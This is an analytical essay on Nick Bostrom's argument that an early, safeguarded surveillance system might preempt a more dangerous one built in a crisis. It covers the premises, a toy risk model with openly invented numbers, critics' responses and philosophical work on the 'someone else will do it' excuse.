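# Can a careful project begun in calm prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis?

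## The argument and where it comes from

According to the preemption argument for surveillance, a society might lower its risk of totalitarian rule if well-meaning people build a powerful surveillance system while conditions are calm, because that system could keep a frightened government from starting a worse one later. Totalitarian rule means rule by a government that controls nearly all of life and tolerates no opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in two sentences near the end of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a long article about dangerous inventions. The argument runs against the common intuition that it is safest not to build a surveillance system at all.

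The argument compares an early project with a crisis project. An early project is a capability that people build in calm conditions, with safeguards, and intend to use sparingly. A crisis project serves the same demand but begins in an emergency. The early project preempts the crisis project if its existence stops the crisis project from starting. Bostrom had surveillance in mind, but people who study emergency legislation or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away) debate similar questions.

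### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom begins by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way of putting a ball back. According to *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, an early version of this worry arguably appears in Bertrand Russell's address to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

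The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, actors' motives vary widely. Many want money, power, status or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for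 it.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

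A civilization could be vulnerable in several ways. Powerful states might gain strong incentives to strike first, many people might each do a little damage that adds up to ruin, or a technology might carry a hidden risk of accident. Surveillance matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance might even make conflicts between states worse.

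Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from that idea required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, since other physicists would have reached the same insight, and Szilard could not have explained the danger to them without spreading it. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the excluded researchers to guess at the reason for it. After the destruction of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, executed people on the spot for possessing them, paid informants, raided homes and monitored communications continuously. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. It also resembles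 a project begun in a crisis, though he does not make that connection.

Not every dangerous technology would make the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might well survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, the world would be vulnerable, because one success anywhere would be enough. When the technology is easier to use and each attack is smaller, the danger depends on how many people would attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment. In a world of nearly eight billion, that is more than seven thousand people, each of whom could destroy a city if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

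### The High-tech Panopticon

Governments could not recall the glass and the batteries, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who is ready to die. Bostrom concludes that the general remedy for a Type-1 vulnerability is policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates an extreme version with a "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

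Everyone in this system wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens may take the tag off only where other sensors do the same job, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government could also use such a system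 for other purposes.

The figure that readers often take from this description, US$140 per person per year, is a threshold, not an estimate of what the system would cost. Bostrom observes that if the price fell to about that level, continuous monitoring of the whole world population would take less than 1 per cent of world output. With some 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill comes to roughly $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1 per cent of world output at purchasing-power parity and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. He thinks the system could pay for itself at that price through ordinary law enforcement, since it would nearly eliminate many crimes if it worked as advertised. This matters for the later argument because governments may want a system with everyday uses for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and may be reluctant to leave it idle.

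Bostrom sees two ways in which a society might arrive at something like the Panopticon. It could drift there as convenient forms of monitoring accumulate until very little more is needed. Or a Type-1 vulnerability could become so obvious that frightened states launch a crash program. They might also, for example, lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. Without such a shock, the will to act may never appear.

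### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues against waiting to build the system until a specific threat justifies the loss of privacy and the risk of abuse, because nobody can build a reliable one quickly. Starting from 2019, he expected the work to take many years, with more time needed to win political support, and the warning might be far shorter. He imagines a leading biology lab publishing a result, and a blogger seeking page views then explaining how anybody could use it to kill on a vast scale. In an unfavourable case, the authorities would have hours or days to respond.

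Bostrom also doubts that people will deal with a danger just because it is great enough. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. This evidence applies imperfectly to surveillance because it concerns agreements between rival states, and a government needs no treaty to watch its own citizens. Bostrom himself observes that states' ability to monitor people is growing much faster than global governance.

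He suggests that a society develop a standby capability for intrusive surveillance and real-time interception, but at first use it far below its full extent. He concedes that this would bring some of the harms of intense social control straight away and might make oppression more likely, and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle. He calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that a later ruler would only have to switch the system on. Safeguards might reduce this danger, such as a design that requires several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

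### Two claims about the risk of totalitarianism

Bostrom makes the preemption argument directly after this admission. Even if a well-intentioned surveillance project inevitably carries a significant risk of totalitarianism, he writes, it does not follow that pursuing the project increases that risk. A less risky project that began in "comparative calm", he suggests, "might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preempting" a riskier, less well-intentioned one that began in a crisis.

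The argument's logic is sound because the risk a project carries is different from the change it makes to the total risk. Estimating that change requires knowing what would happen if nobody ever started the early project. If there would be a good chance of someone building a badly designed system in a panic, a careful system could carry real danger and still reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

Bostrom then makes a separate claim that does not depend on preemption. Even if the early project did raise the risk of totalitarianism on balance, he writes, "it might be worth accepting that risk" for a general ability to protect civilization against Type-1 threats, or for the other benefits of very effective policing. A person could accept this trade of more danger from tyranny for less danger from catastrophe while believing that no crisis project would ever have come. Someone who regards easy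 mass destruction as fantasy could still accept the preemption claim, provided they expect governments to panic over smaller dangers such as ordinary terrorism.

Bostrom hedges both claims with "might", attaches no probability to either, and cites no historical case for preemption. He also does not recommend building the system, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He claims to have found a pro tanto reason, meaning one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh. He thinks its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He says he wrote almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known, and asks readers not to conclude that he thinks they are weak.

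In the passage, Bostrom stipulates that the early project is also less risky and better intentioned than the later one. A project begun in calm need not be either. An ambitious ruler can begin a surveillance program in a quiet decade, and an honest legislature can begin one in an emergency. If a safer project does take the place of a more dangerous one, the risk falls almost by definition. It is harder to establish that starting early tends to produce the safer project, and that this project takes the other's place.

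The preemption claim is also in some tension with the argument about short warnings. If a black ball leaves only hours or days to respond, no state has time for a crisis project, so there is nothing to preempt. If states have years for a crash program, the protective case for building in advance is weaker. The claims fit together best in a middle range of cases, where the danger becomes apparent through attacks that society survives, and governments respond with a program that takes years to complete and outlasts the fear that started it. Such a program might come too late to prevent the first attacks and remain a political danger long afterwards.

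### What would have to be true

Bostrom does not break the preemption claim into steps. Reconstructed, it needs five premises:

1. Without an early project, a crisis project is likely.
2. The crisis project would be more dangerous than the early one.
3. The early project would displace the crisis project, so that in an emergency the government would use the existing system instead of building another.
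4. The early project's safeguards would last, both during the emergency and after it.
5. The early project's own risks, including the risk that others imitate it, are smaller than the risk it removes.

Bostrom's remarks on frightened states and crash programs are his support for the claim that a crisis project is likely. But his article also gives reasons for doubt. He allows that the will to act may never form without a spectacular warning, and that society may drift into near-total surveillance without any shock. An early system with good safeguards might still benefit a drifting society, but it would do so by improving on the drift, so the comparison with a crisis project would no longer apply.

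The premise that the crisis project would be worse is supported by imagined scenes of raids and summary executions in the easy-nukes story, and of a hundred innocent people imprisoned for each plotter. These scenes are vivid and not implausible, but they illustrate the premise without giving evidence for it. A critic can fairly ask how governments have behaved in actual emergencies.

Bostrom's only support for the claim that the early project would take the place of a crisis project is the word "preempting". The government could still build the crisis project, either alongside the early one or on top of it. Society would then bear the risks of both, and the early project may have made the later one cheaper and quicker to build by training its staff and laying its cables. Bostrom doesn't explain in the passage why a government that already had a restrained system would be content with it after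 an attack that the system had failed to prevent.

Lasting safeguards matter for a related reason. A safeguard is a technical or legal limit on who may use a system, for what and for how long. If officials remove those limits in the first weeks of an emergency, the early project becomes a crisis project and they have no need to start another. The early project would, in a sense, have displaced the later one, but the danger would have arrived sooner than if officials had started from nothing.

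The comparison between the early project's own risks and the risk it removes depends on magnitudes that Bostrom does not estimate. He does, however, supply some of the doubts. In an endnote to the sentence just before the preemption passage, number 55, he lists three ways in which a well-intentioned project could go wrong:

- People may subvert the project as they implement it.
- The system may have bugs or flaws in its institutional design that come to light only after a period of normal operation.
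- A system that works exactly as intended, and stays uncorrupted, may inspire others to create surveillance systems that lack its democratic safeguards.

Subversion or hidden flaws could cause the safeguards to fail over time. Hidden flaws are a particular problem for a standby capability, because operators who run a system at a fraction of its power have little chance to learn how it behaves at full power. Imitation is harder to guard against through design. Others may copy the system because it succeeds, and the original's consent rules and audits do not protect people who live under a copy.

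### How readers received the article

Much of the published debate has been about whether Bostrom was recommending the Panopticon at all. In *Existential security* (2023), the security studies scholars Hobson and Corry saw his article as the most dramatic sign of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead. They also cited Cremer and Kemp's 2021 criticism that Bostrom conflates risk with security and so calls for urgent, exceptional measures against the mere conditions in which a threat could arise. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thought that Hobson and Corry had misunderstood Bostrom. On his reading, Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

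The same dispute arose in the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum. Several commenters objected that Tabarrok had treated analysis as advocacy. He replied by pointing to the list of policy implications at the start of Bostrom's article, which says that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require ubiquitous, real-time worldwide surveillance. The commenters have the stronger case, because the statement describes what protection would require, and Bostrom doesn't say whether protection would be worth that surveillance. But Tabarrok's reading is understandable, since the list is one of the first things a reader sees.

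Substantive criticism focused on the dangers of surveillance itself. Tabarrok argued that a global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to survive, would suppress useful inventions along with harmful ones, and would have its own reasons to seek destructive technology. He concluded that it would probably increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Another forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, starts from a best case with good operators, a system that rarely fails, public consent and worldwide coverage. Even then, it argues, surveillance would harm free thought, eccentricity and trust. If the operators cannot be assumed to be good, it adds the risk of totalitarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can later remove. It also warns that governments with the infrastructure in place would have incentives to extend its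 use from preventing catastrophes to policing ordinary crime and perhaps peaceful protest. Ćirković described a vicious circle in which surveillance that creeps toward totalitarianism radicalises more people, who then join the apocalyptic residual and increase the threat that justified the surveillance.

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's article. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that reasoning from extreme and unlikely scenarios leads to poor policy, as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". He wanted a search for unfamiliar downsides of governance to match Bostrom's search for unfamiliar upsides.

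The most sympathetic response came from Michael Nielsen. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he called the article important and its surveillance answer extreme, then asked whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a regime that would protect at least the liberties people enjoy today while suppressing catastrophic risks. He was encouraged that most existing surveillance regimes developed with little outside oversight, because this leaves many obvious improvements to try. His idea is close in spirit to an early project. Yet Nielsen also thought the extreme version was best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and some catastrophic technology is imminent, and a government deciding then would be deciding in a crisis.

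None of these six responses deals with the preemption passage. Critics of surveillance mostly compare it with the world as it is. Tabarrok does this openly, warning against comparing an imperfect arrangement with a perfect but unattainable one and then comparing a realistic world state with today's decentralized order. Under Bostrom's argument, surveillance should be compared with whatever a government would build after a catastrophe, and the objections about dissent, lock-in and expanding purposes could apply to that system with equal or greater force. Tabarrok comes closest to addressing the passage in a reply to a commenter who suggested that strong surveillance might be temporary. He answered that such powers are extremely difficult to take back and that Bostrom describes no mechanism by which a surveillance state would reliably step down. If Tabarrok is right, an early project would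 be about as permanent as one begun in a crisis, and any advantage would have to come from better design and conduct.

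## What it means for a project to lower overall risk

Whether an early project lowers risk depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody started it. Foresters make a similar comparison when they light a controlled burn in cool, damp weather. The fire may escape, but it uses up fuel that would otherwise feed a wildfire in a dry summer. The burn only adds danger in a forest where wildfires never start, so whether it is wise depends on how likely a wildfire was and whether the burned strip would stop it.

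Neither side of the debate has estimated the baseline, and no good estimates exist, but a simple model shows which numbers matter most.

### A model with invented numbers

The following model is this report's own illustration, not Bostrom's or his critics', and its numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. It covers one country over a long period, perhaps fifty years, and counts only one harm, lasting tyranny.

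Suppose nobody starts an early project. Let c be the chance that the government builds a crisis project during the period, and h the chance that this project ends in lasting tyranny. The baseline risk is then c × h.

Now suppose that somebody does build the early project. Four more quantities are needed:

- e is the chance that the early project leads to tyranny before any crisis, for instance because officials subvert it.
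- d is the chance of displacement, which means that in the crisis the government uses the early system instead of building another.
- m is the chance of tyranny when the government uses the early system in the crisis.
- k is the chance of tyranny when displacement fails and the government builds a crisis project anyway, beside the early one or on top of it. This outcome is called addition.

The risk of tyranny with the early project is:

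e + (1 − e) × c × [d × m + (1 − d) × k]

The early project brings tyranny in calm times with probability e. If it does not, the kind of emergency that would have led to a crisis project still occurs with probability c. The government then either uses the early system, at risk m, or builds another one, at risk k. The term in square brackets is the average of those two risks, weighted by how likely each response is.

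Let c be 0.3, h 0.2, e 0.01 and m 0.05. The baseline risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. Suppose also that a failed displacement is no worse than a crisis project alone, so that k is 0.2, and that displacement succeeds six times in ten. The average in the brackets is then 0.11, and the total risk is about 4.3 per cent, more than a quarter below the baseline. Roughly 1.9 points of this come from the chance that the early system itself produces tyranny, in calm or in crisis. The other 2.4 points come from crisis projects that it fails to stop.

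The table shows how this result changes with two of the assumptions. The last column gives the value of d at which the early project neither raises nor lowers the risk.

| Assumptions | Risk without the early project | Risk with it, if d = 0.6 | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3, k = 0.2 | 6% | 4.3% | 0.21 |
| c = 0.3, k = 0.3 | 6% | 5.5% | 0.53 |
| c = 0.05, k = 0.2 | 1% | 1.5% | none |

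In the first case, the early project can fail to displace the crisis project almost four times in five without raising overall risk. This is because the early system is assumed to be four times safer in a crisis than its rival, and its peacetime risk is small. So a defender of preemption does not always have to show that governments would usually be content with the system they have.

That case also assumes that a failed early project leaves nothing behind for the crisis project to use. It might leave trained staff, sensors and databases. If these raise k from 0.2 to 0.3, displacement has to succeed more than half the time for the early project to lower overall risk. At d = 0.4, the early project would increase the risk to 6.9 per cent. Whether the project helps or harms can therefore depend on a difference in k that nobody could measure in advance.

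When c is only 0.05, the baseline risk is 1 per cent, the same as the risk the early project carries before any crisis. Even if the government were certain to use the early system, the project would raise the total risk to about 1.2 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, c has to be above roughly 7 per cent for the project to lower the risk at all, and above 11 per cent if displacement succeeds six times in ten. A person who thinks crisis projects are rare should therefore reject the preemption argument, however good the design is.

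The safeguards affect the overall risk through m. If officials drop them in the emergency and m rises to 0.2, the early system is as dangerous in a crisis as the project it replaces. The risk in the first case is then 6.9 per cent whatever the value of d, because the government has exchanged one dangerous system for another and society has also faced the peacetime risk.

A shorter rule gives nearly the same answers. The early project lowers the risk of tyranny if e is less than c times the difference between h and the average in the brackets. In the first case, the project adds 1 point of risk and removes about 2.7. Choosing realistic values requires evidence. The record of past emergencies is relevant to h, how governments treat the systems they already own is relevant to d, and how legal limits fare under pressure is relevant to m and k.

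### When the project changes the chance of a crisis

The calculation so far assumes that the early project doesn't change c. It might lower c by catching attackers before they cause the event that would have frightened the government. If c fell by half, the risk in the first case would drop to 2.6 per cent. But a standby capability that mostly lies idle will catch fewer attackers, so the restraint that keeps e small also limits how far the project can reduce c.

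The project might also raise c, through Ćirković's vicious circle, in which surveillance radicalises people, or by lowering the threshold for action. A crash program takes years of funding and political will, while a standby capability may need only an order. A government could therefore switch on an existing system after a scare too small or too brief to start a crisis project. With the early project in place, c has to include these occasions too.

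This matters most for sudden threats, which leave no time for a crisis project. With a standby capability, even a few days' warning exposes society to m. Ordinary terrorism could have a similar effect. Bostrom remarks in an endnote that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificantly small by the standards of his article, but a frightened government is unlikely to apply those standards.

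In the first case, a rise in c from 30 to 46 per cent would cancel the benefit of the early project. If failed displacement is worse, with k at 0.3, a rise to 34 per cent would be enough to cancel it.

### Adding the threat itself

The overall risk is the risk of catastrophe from the system plus the risk from the threat it is meant to stop, so tyranny is only part of it. Bostrom's second claim, that a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, is about this overall risk.

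Suppose the early project raises the risk of tyranny from 6 to 6.8 per cent. In the model, this happens when k is 0.3 and displacement succeeds about 42 per cent of the time. Suppose the project also lowers the risk of civilizational devastation from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The total risk then falls from 8 to 7.3 per cent. The project has failed to preempt tyranny, but it has reduced overall risk by stopping attacks.

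The sum double-counts any future that contains both harms, but this makes little difference to the result. If the two harms were independent, the chance of at least one of them would fall from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent. They are unlikely to be independent, because a devastating attack is one of the most likely causes of a crisis project. A system that prevents attacks may therefore reduce both harms.

Tyranny might also cause devastation. Bostrom considers regimes that jointly reach his threshold by killing their own people. Today a ruler who tried this would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but a centralized AI police force and robots that could replace workers might remove those restraints. He adds that in many such scenarios the ruler would also have less reason to kill. In another endnote, he says that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish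 decisions that expose civilization to accidents. The assumed fall from 2 to 0.5 per cent must be the net change after including such effects.

Lowering overall risk also requires more than one country. A state that watches its own territory perfectly is still exposed to a pathogen released elsewhere, and Bostrom concludes that in such a case it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. An early project limited to one country might carry the full risk of tyranny there while removing only a small part of the global danger.

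A harder problem is that adding the percentages treats the two harms as equally bad. In the example, tyranny rises by 0.8 points and devastation falls by 1.5, so the trade is favourable only if a lasting tyranny is less than about 1.9 times as bad as a devastation. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold for devastation below human extinction. He reasoned that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. That is plausible, but it does not show how much risk of tyranny they would accept.

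The answer depends on what kind of tyranny they have in mind. Thirty years of dictatorship in one country is terrible, but most people would probably think the death of 15 per cent of humanity worse. A worldwide tyranny that never ended might amount to an existential catastrophe, whereas civilization could recover from many of the events that Bostrom counts as devastation. If permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as devastation, the project in the example does more harm than good, because the added tyranny counts as much as 8 points of devastation and the project removes only 1.5. So people who agree on every probability in the model could still disagree about whether to build.

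### "If I don't, someone else will"

The preemption argument resembles a familiar excuse. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* illustrates the excuse with a July 2002 remark by Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, that if Britain didn't supply arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Anyone who builds a surveillance system because a worse one would otherwise appear reasons similarly, and it is fair to ask whether their reasoning is any better.

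Bostrom himself criticises the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway, in endnote 34 of the same article. Writing about dangerous technologies in general, he argues that it can help to "buy a little time" even if every bad technology is bound to arrive. Developers who make this excuse, he writes, tend to overlook how their work affects timing. If the work made no difference to when the technology appeared, it would seem to be a waste of effort, and they should stop. If it does make a difference, even a month could matter in some scenarios, such as when the technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are ready.

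The note does not refute the preemption argument, because an early builder hopes to change which system society ends up with, and a project could do that without changing when the technology arrives. Elsewhere in the article, Bostrom observes that the timing of an invention influences the social and political conditions in which it appears, which is a reason to prefer a calm beginning. He also holds that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the destructive ones they guard against.

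But an early project brings forward the date when a ruler could find a working system of total surveillance ready for use. In the model, this risk belongs in e, and it grows with time. If a standby capability carried a 0.05 per cent risk of tyranny each year, e would reach about 1 per cent after twenty years of waiting and about 2 per cent after forty. Every decade of calm between the early project and the crisis weakens the case for having begun so soon. A builder who could safely wait ten years and still start before the emergency has a reason to wait.

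For half a century, philosophers have studied the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Jonathan Glover's main example in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover points out that the same reasoning would excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs too.

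Glover nevertheless took the argument seriously, because he thought that consequences determine what people ought to do. He replied that "someone else will do it" does not show that the total consequences are the same either way. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what colleagues consider respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly will have to keep up a deception for years, which may damage their honesty elsewhere. Glover conceded that these side effects might be too weak to decide the question for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

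Surveillance projects can have similar side effects. If respected people build a careful system, they may make surveillance more respectable, and they will be in a weaker position to oppose a harsher system later. In the model, this would raise c or k.

Glover's essay also applies to projects with many builders. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. When the bandits begin to have moral doubts, each instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers still lose their whole lunch, yet no bandit has done any villager a noticeable harm. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An engineer who adds one component to a surveillance system is likewise responsible for a share of e, even if the component seems too small to matter.

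The philosopher William MacAskill made a more hopeful argument from replacement. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he calculated that a charity worker who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of one life a week if the next applicant, who sets the baseline, would have saved nine. He applied the same reasoning to people who lower harm from inside a harmful enterprise, citing Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But the factories already existed and the war had already begun, so in terms of the model, c was 1 and d was close to 1, whereas the builder of an early project has to guess both values.

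The difference also changes who is harmed. MacAskill thinks harmful work is easiest to justify when everyone it hurts would have been hurt anyway. In the model's first case, no crisis project would have come in 70 per cent of possible futures. If the early project leads to tyranny in one of those futures, its victims would otherwise have been free. MacAskill allows that a person may sometimes create a new threat to achieve a much greater good, as when an air force bombs an arms factory to shorten a war and foresees that some civilians will die. But he notes that it does not seem right to cause a hundred civilian deaths to save a hundred and one other civilians. By that standard, a fall in risk from 6 to 5.5 per cent would not justify building the system, even if the estimate were exact.

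In most of these cases, only one person can fill the position, which may not be true of surveillance. Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, limits the problem to actions that only one actor can perform at a time, so that a better actor keeps a worse one out. One of his examples is Talisman Oil, a Canadian company with a minority stake in a Sudanese oil venture whose revenues helped pay for a civil war. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold the stake to an Indian company that was less susceptible to such pressure. Wisor sets aside cases in which the harms add up, such as a war in which each dealer's sales put more weapons into circulation.

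Surveillance could follow either pattern. A government that wants only one system, and already has it, is like the buyer of a single stake. If its agencies each want their own, the situation is more like the war with many arms dealers, where a conscientious dealer only adds to the supply. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, draws a related distinction. When people can trade many units, the least moral trader determines how much is traded in total, a process the paper calls "market selection". Earlier experiments had ruled this out by letting each person trade at most one unit. If demand for surveillance works like a market without such a limit, the least scrupulous builder determines how much of it there will be, and a careful early project does little to reduce the total.

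Some people reject the whole comparison because they think no one should build an instrument of tyranny, even to prevent somebody else from building a worse one. Glover calls a version of this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. He objects that people who act on it may preserve their own moral purity while others suffer as a result. Wisor takes a middle position. Acting in place of someone worse may be permissible or even obligatory, but it remains objectionable and brings further duties: to condemn the practice openly, to compensate the people it harms, and to work for rules that make such choices rarer. On this view, a builder who sincerely relied on preemption would also campaign for laws that make a crisis project less likely. If the campaign succeeded, it would lower c and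 might remove the reason for building the early system.

### Why builders may misjudge the baseline

The case for an early project depends heavily on c and d. The people most likely to estimate these values want to build the project, and they have several reasons to guess too high.

Some of these are plain interests. A large crisis risk justifies a budget, and a high chance of displacement justifies the particular design on offer. Belief in a likely replacement can also reduce blame. *If not me, then who?* (2024), a psychology paper in *Cognition*, proposes a model that predicts people will hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. If that is right, builders who expect criticism have a motive to believe that somebody worse would have taken their place.

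Experiments suggest that people lean on this belief more when no clear social norm marks an action as immoral. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied whether people justify self-interested choices with the "replacement excuse" that someone else would otherwise do the same. In an earlier version of the study (2017), participants did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant would otherwise have done so. The 2023 version is more cautious, and describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect. Choices in an experiment are very different from decisions about a government program. Still, people disagree about whether building a standby surveillance system is wrong, so the excuse may appeal to those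 deciding whether to build one.

Honest builders could make the same mistake through selection. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many actors share a goal but judge the evidence differently and any of them can act alone. Even a very unwise action then becomes likely, because only one actor has to misjudge it. Suppose that an early project would do harm, and that each of ten independent groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one group builds it is 65 per cent, rising to 88 per cent with twenty groups. The group that goes ahead will tend to be the one with the highest estimates of c and d, so the existence of a project is weak evidence that its builders judged the baseline correctly. The curse is milder if a project needs a public vote in a legislature than if an agency can begin in secret.

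The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, shows that a project can continue after the baseline that justified it no longer holds. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that Hitler's enthusiasm for a bomb was limited. The scientists could not have known this, and with a rival state at war, caution may have been reasonable. Bostrom also notes that they kept working after Germany was defeated, though Japan was still fighting and some of them may have had other reasons to continue. Most of the scientists favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little say.

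Estimates of d have their own weakness. Builders judge in calm conditions whether their system would satisfy a government, but other people will make the decision, after an attack that the system may have failed to prevent. Builders who consider the safeguards their system's main virtue may find it hard to imagine officials blaming those safeguards for the failure.

The public may make the opposite error and set c too low while the builders set it too high, because people in quiet times often underrate the chance of an emergency. Bostrom compares a world that puts off its precautions to a sleeper who expects to leap out of bed when the alarm sounds. Experience will do little to correct either error. If no crisis project appears, the builders can credit their own system, although the result would have been the same if nobody had ever intended to start a crisis project. If one does appear,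 they can say that it would have been worse without them. As a partial check, people with nothing to gain from the project could estimate c and d before work begins and name the events that would end the case for it. For a scientist who worked on the atomic bomb only because Germany might build one, Germany's surrender would have been such an event.

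## Whether systems begun in a crisis are more dangerous

The preemption argument works only if a crisis project would be more dangerous than the early project that displaces it. The model's first case assumed that the crisis project would be four times as dangerous. If the real gap is much smaller, building early gains little.

Several features of a crisis could make a surveillance project worse. Fear may lead voters and legislators to accept measures they would otherwise refuse. Haste leaves designers little time to test a system or consider alternatives. Secrecy hides mistakes and abuses from people who would object to them. Deference to the president or prime minister, and to the agencies below them, weakens the resistance of courts and legislatures. A visible threat adds to all of these pressures, but it could also make a system better, because designers can see what they have to guard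 against.

A system begun in calm would face the same pressures once an emergency came. Frightened officials would still decide whom to watch and for how long. The system's advantage must therefore come from what its builders settled beforehand, such as who holds the data and whose consent the operators need.

Bostrom gives an extreme example of a crisis in which the public, after the loss of a few great cities, supports jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. His threshold for locking people up, a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, implies roughly the same ratio, since 99 of every 100 people right at the threshold would be innocent. If one person in a million is a plotter, the policy would imprison about 770,000 innocent people worldwide.

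Yet people could support this policy without panicking. If each plotter would otherwise destroy a city, someone who calmly counted lives might choose it too. The example shows that a grave threat can lead to harsh measures, but not that fear makes them harsher than the threat warrants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal scholars disputed whether fear has that effect.

### Whether fear makes people accept too much

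According to the panic thesis, fear in an emergency leads people to support unwise and excessive measures. *Libertarian Panics* (Vermeule, 2005) lists the mechanisms that defenders of the thesis propose. People rely on mental shortcuts, such as judging an attack likely because they can easily picture one. They treat their neighbours' alarm as evidence, and their own alarm then persuades others. Some hide their doubts to fit in. Officials may panic too, or may supply what frightened voters demand. The measures tend to fall on noncitizens and other outsiders.

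The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule developed the main case against the thesis. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they defended courts' long-standing practice of deferring to the executive in emergencies. They were answering civil libertarians who wanted courts to enforce the US Constitution as strictly in an emergency as in normal times.

Posner and Vermeule accepted that people and officials panic, but argued that fear is often the correct response to a threat. They also found little evidence that constitutions, laws or institutions can control a panic. The panic thesis, as they understood it, requires people to restrain themselves while they are still afraid.

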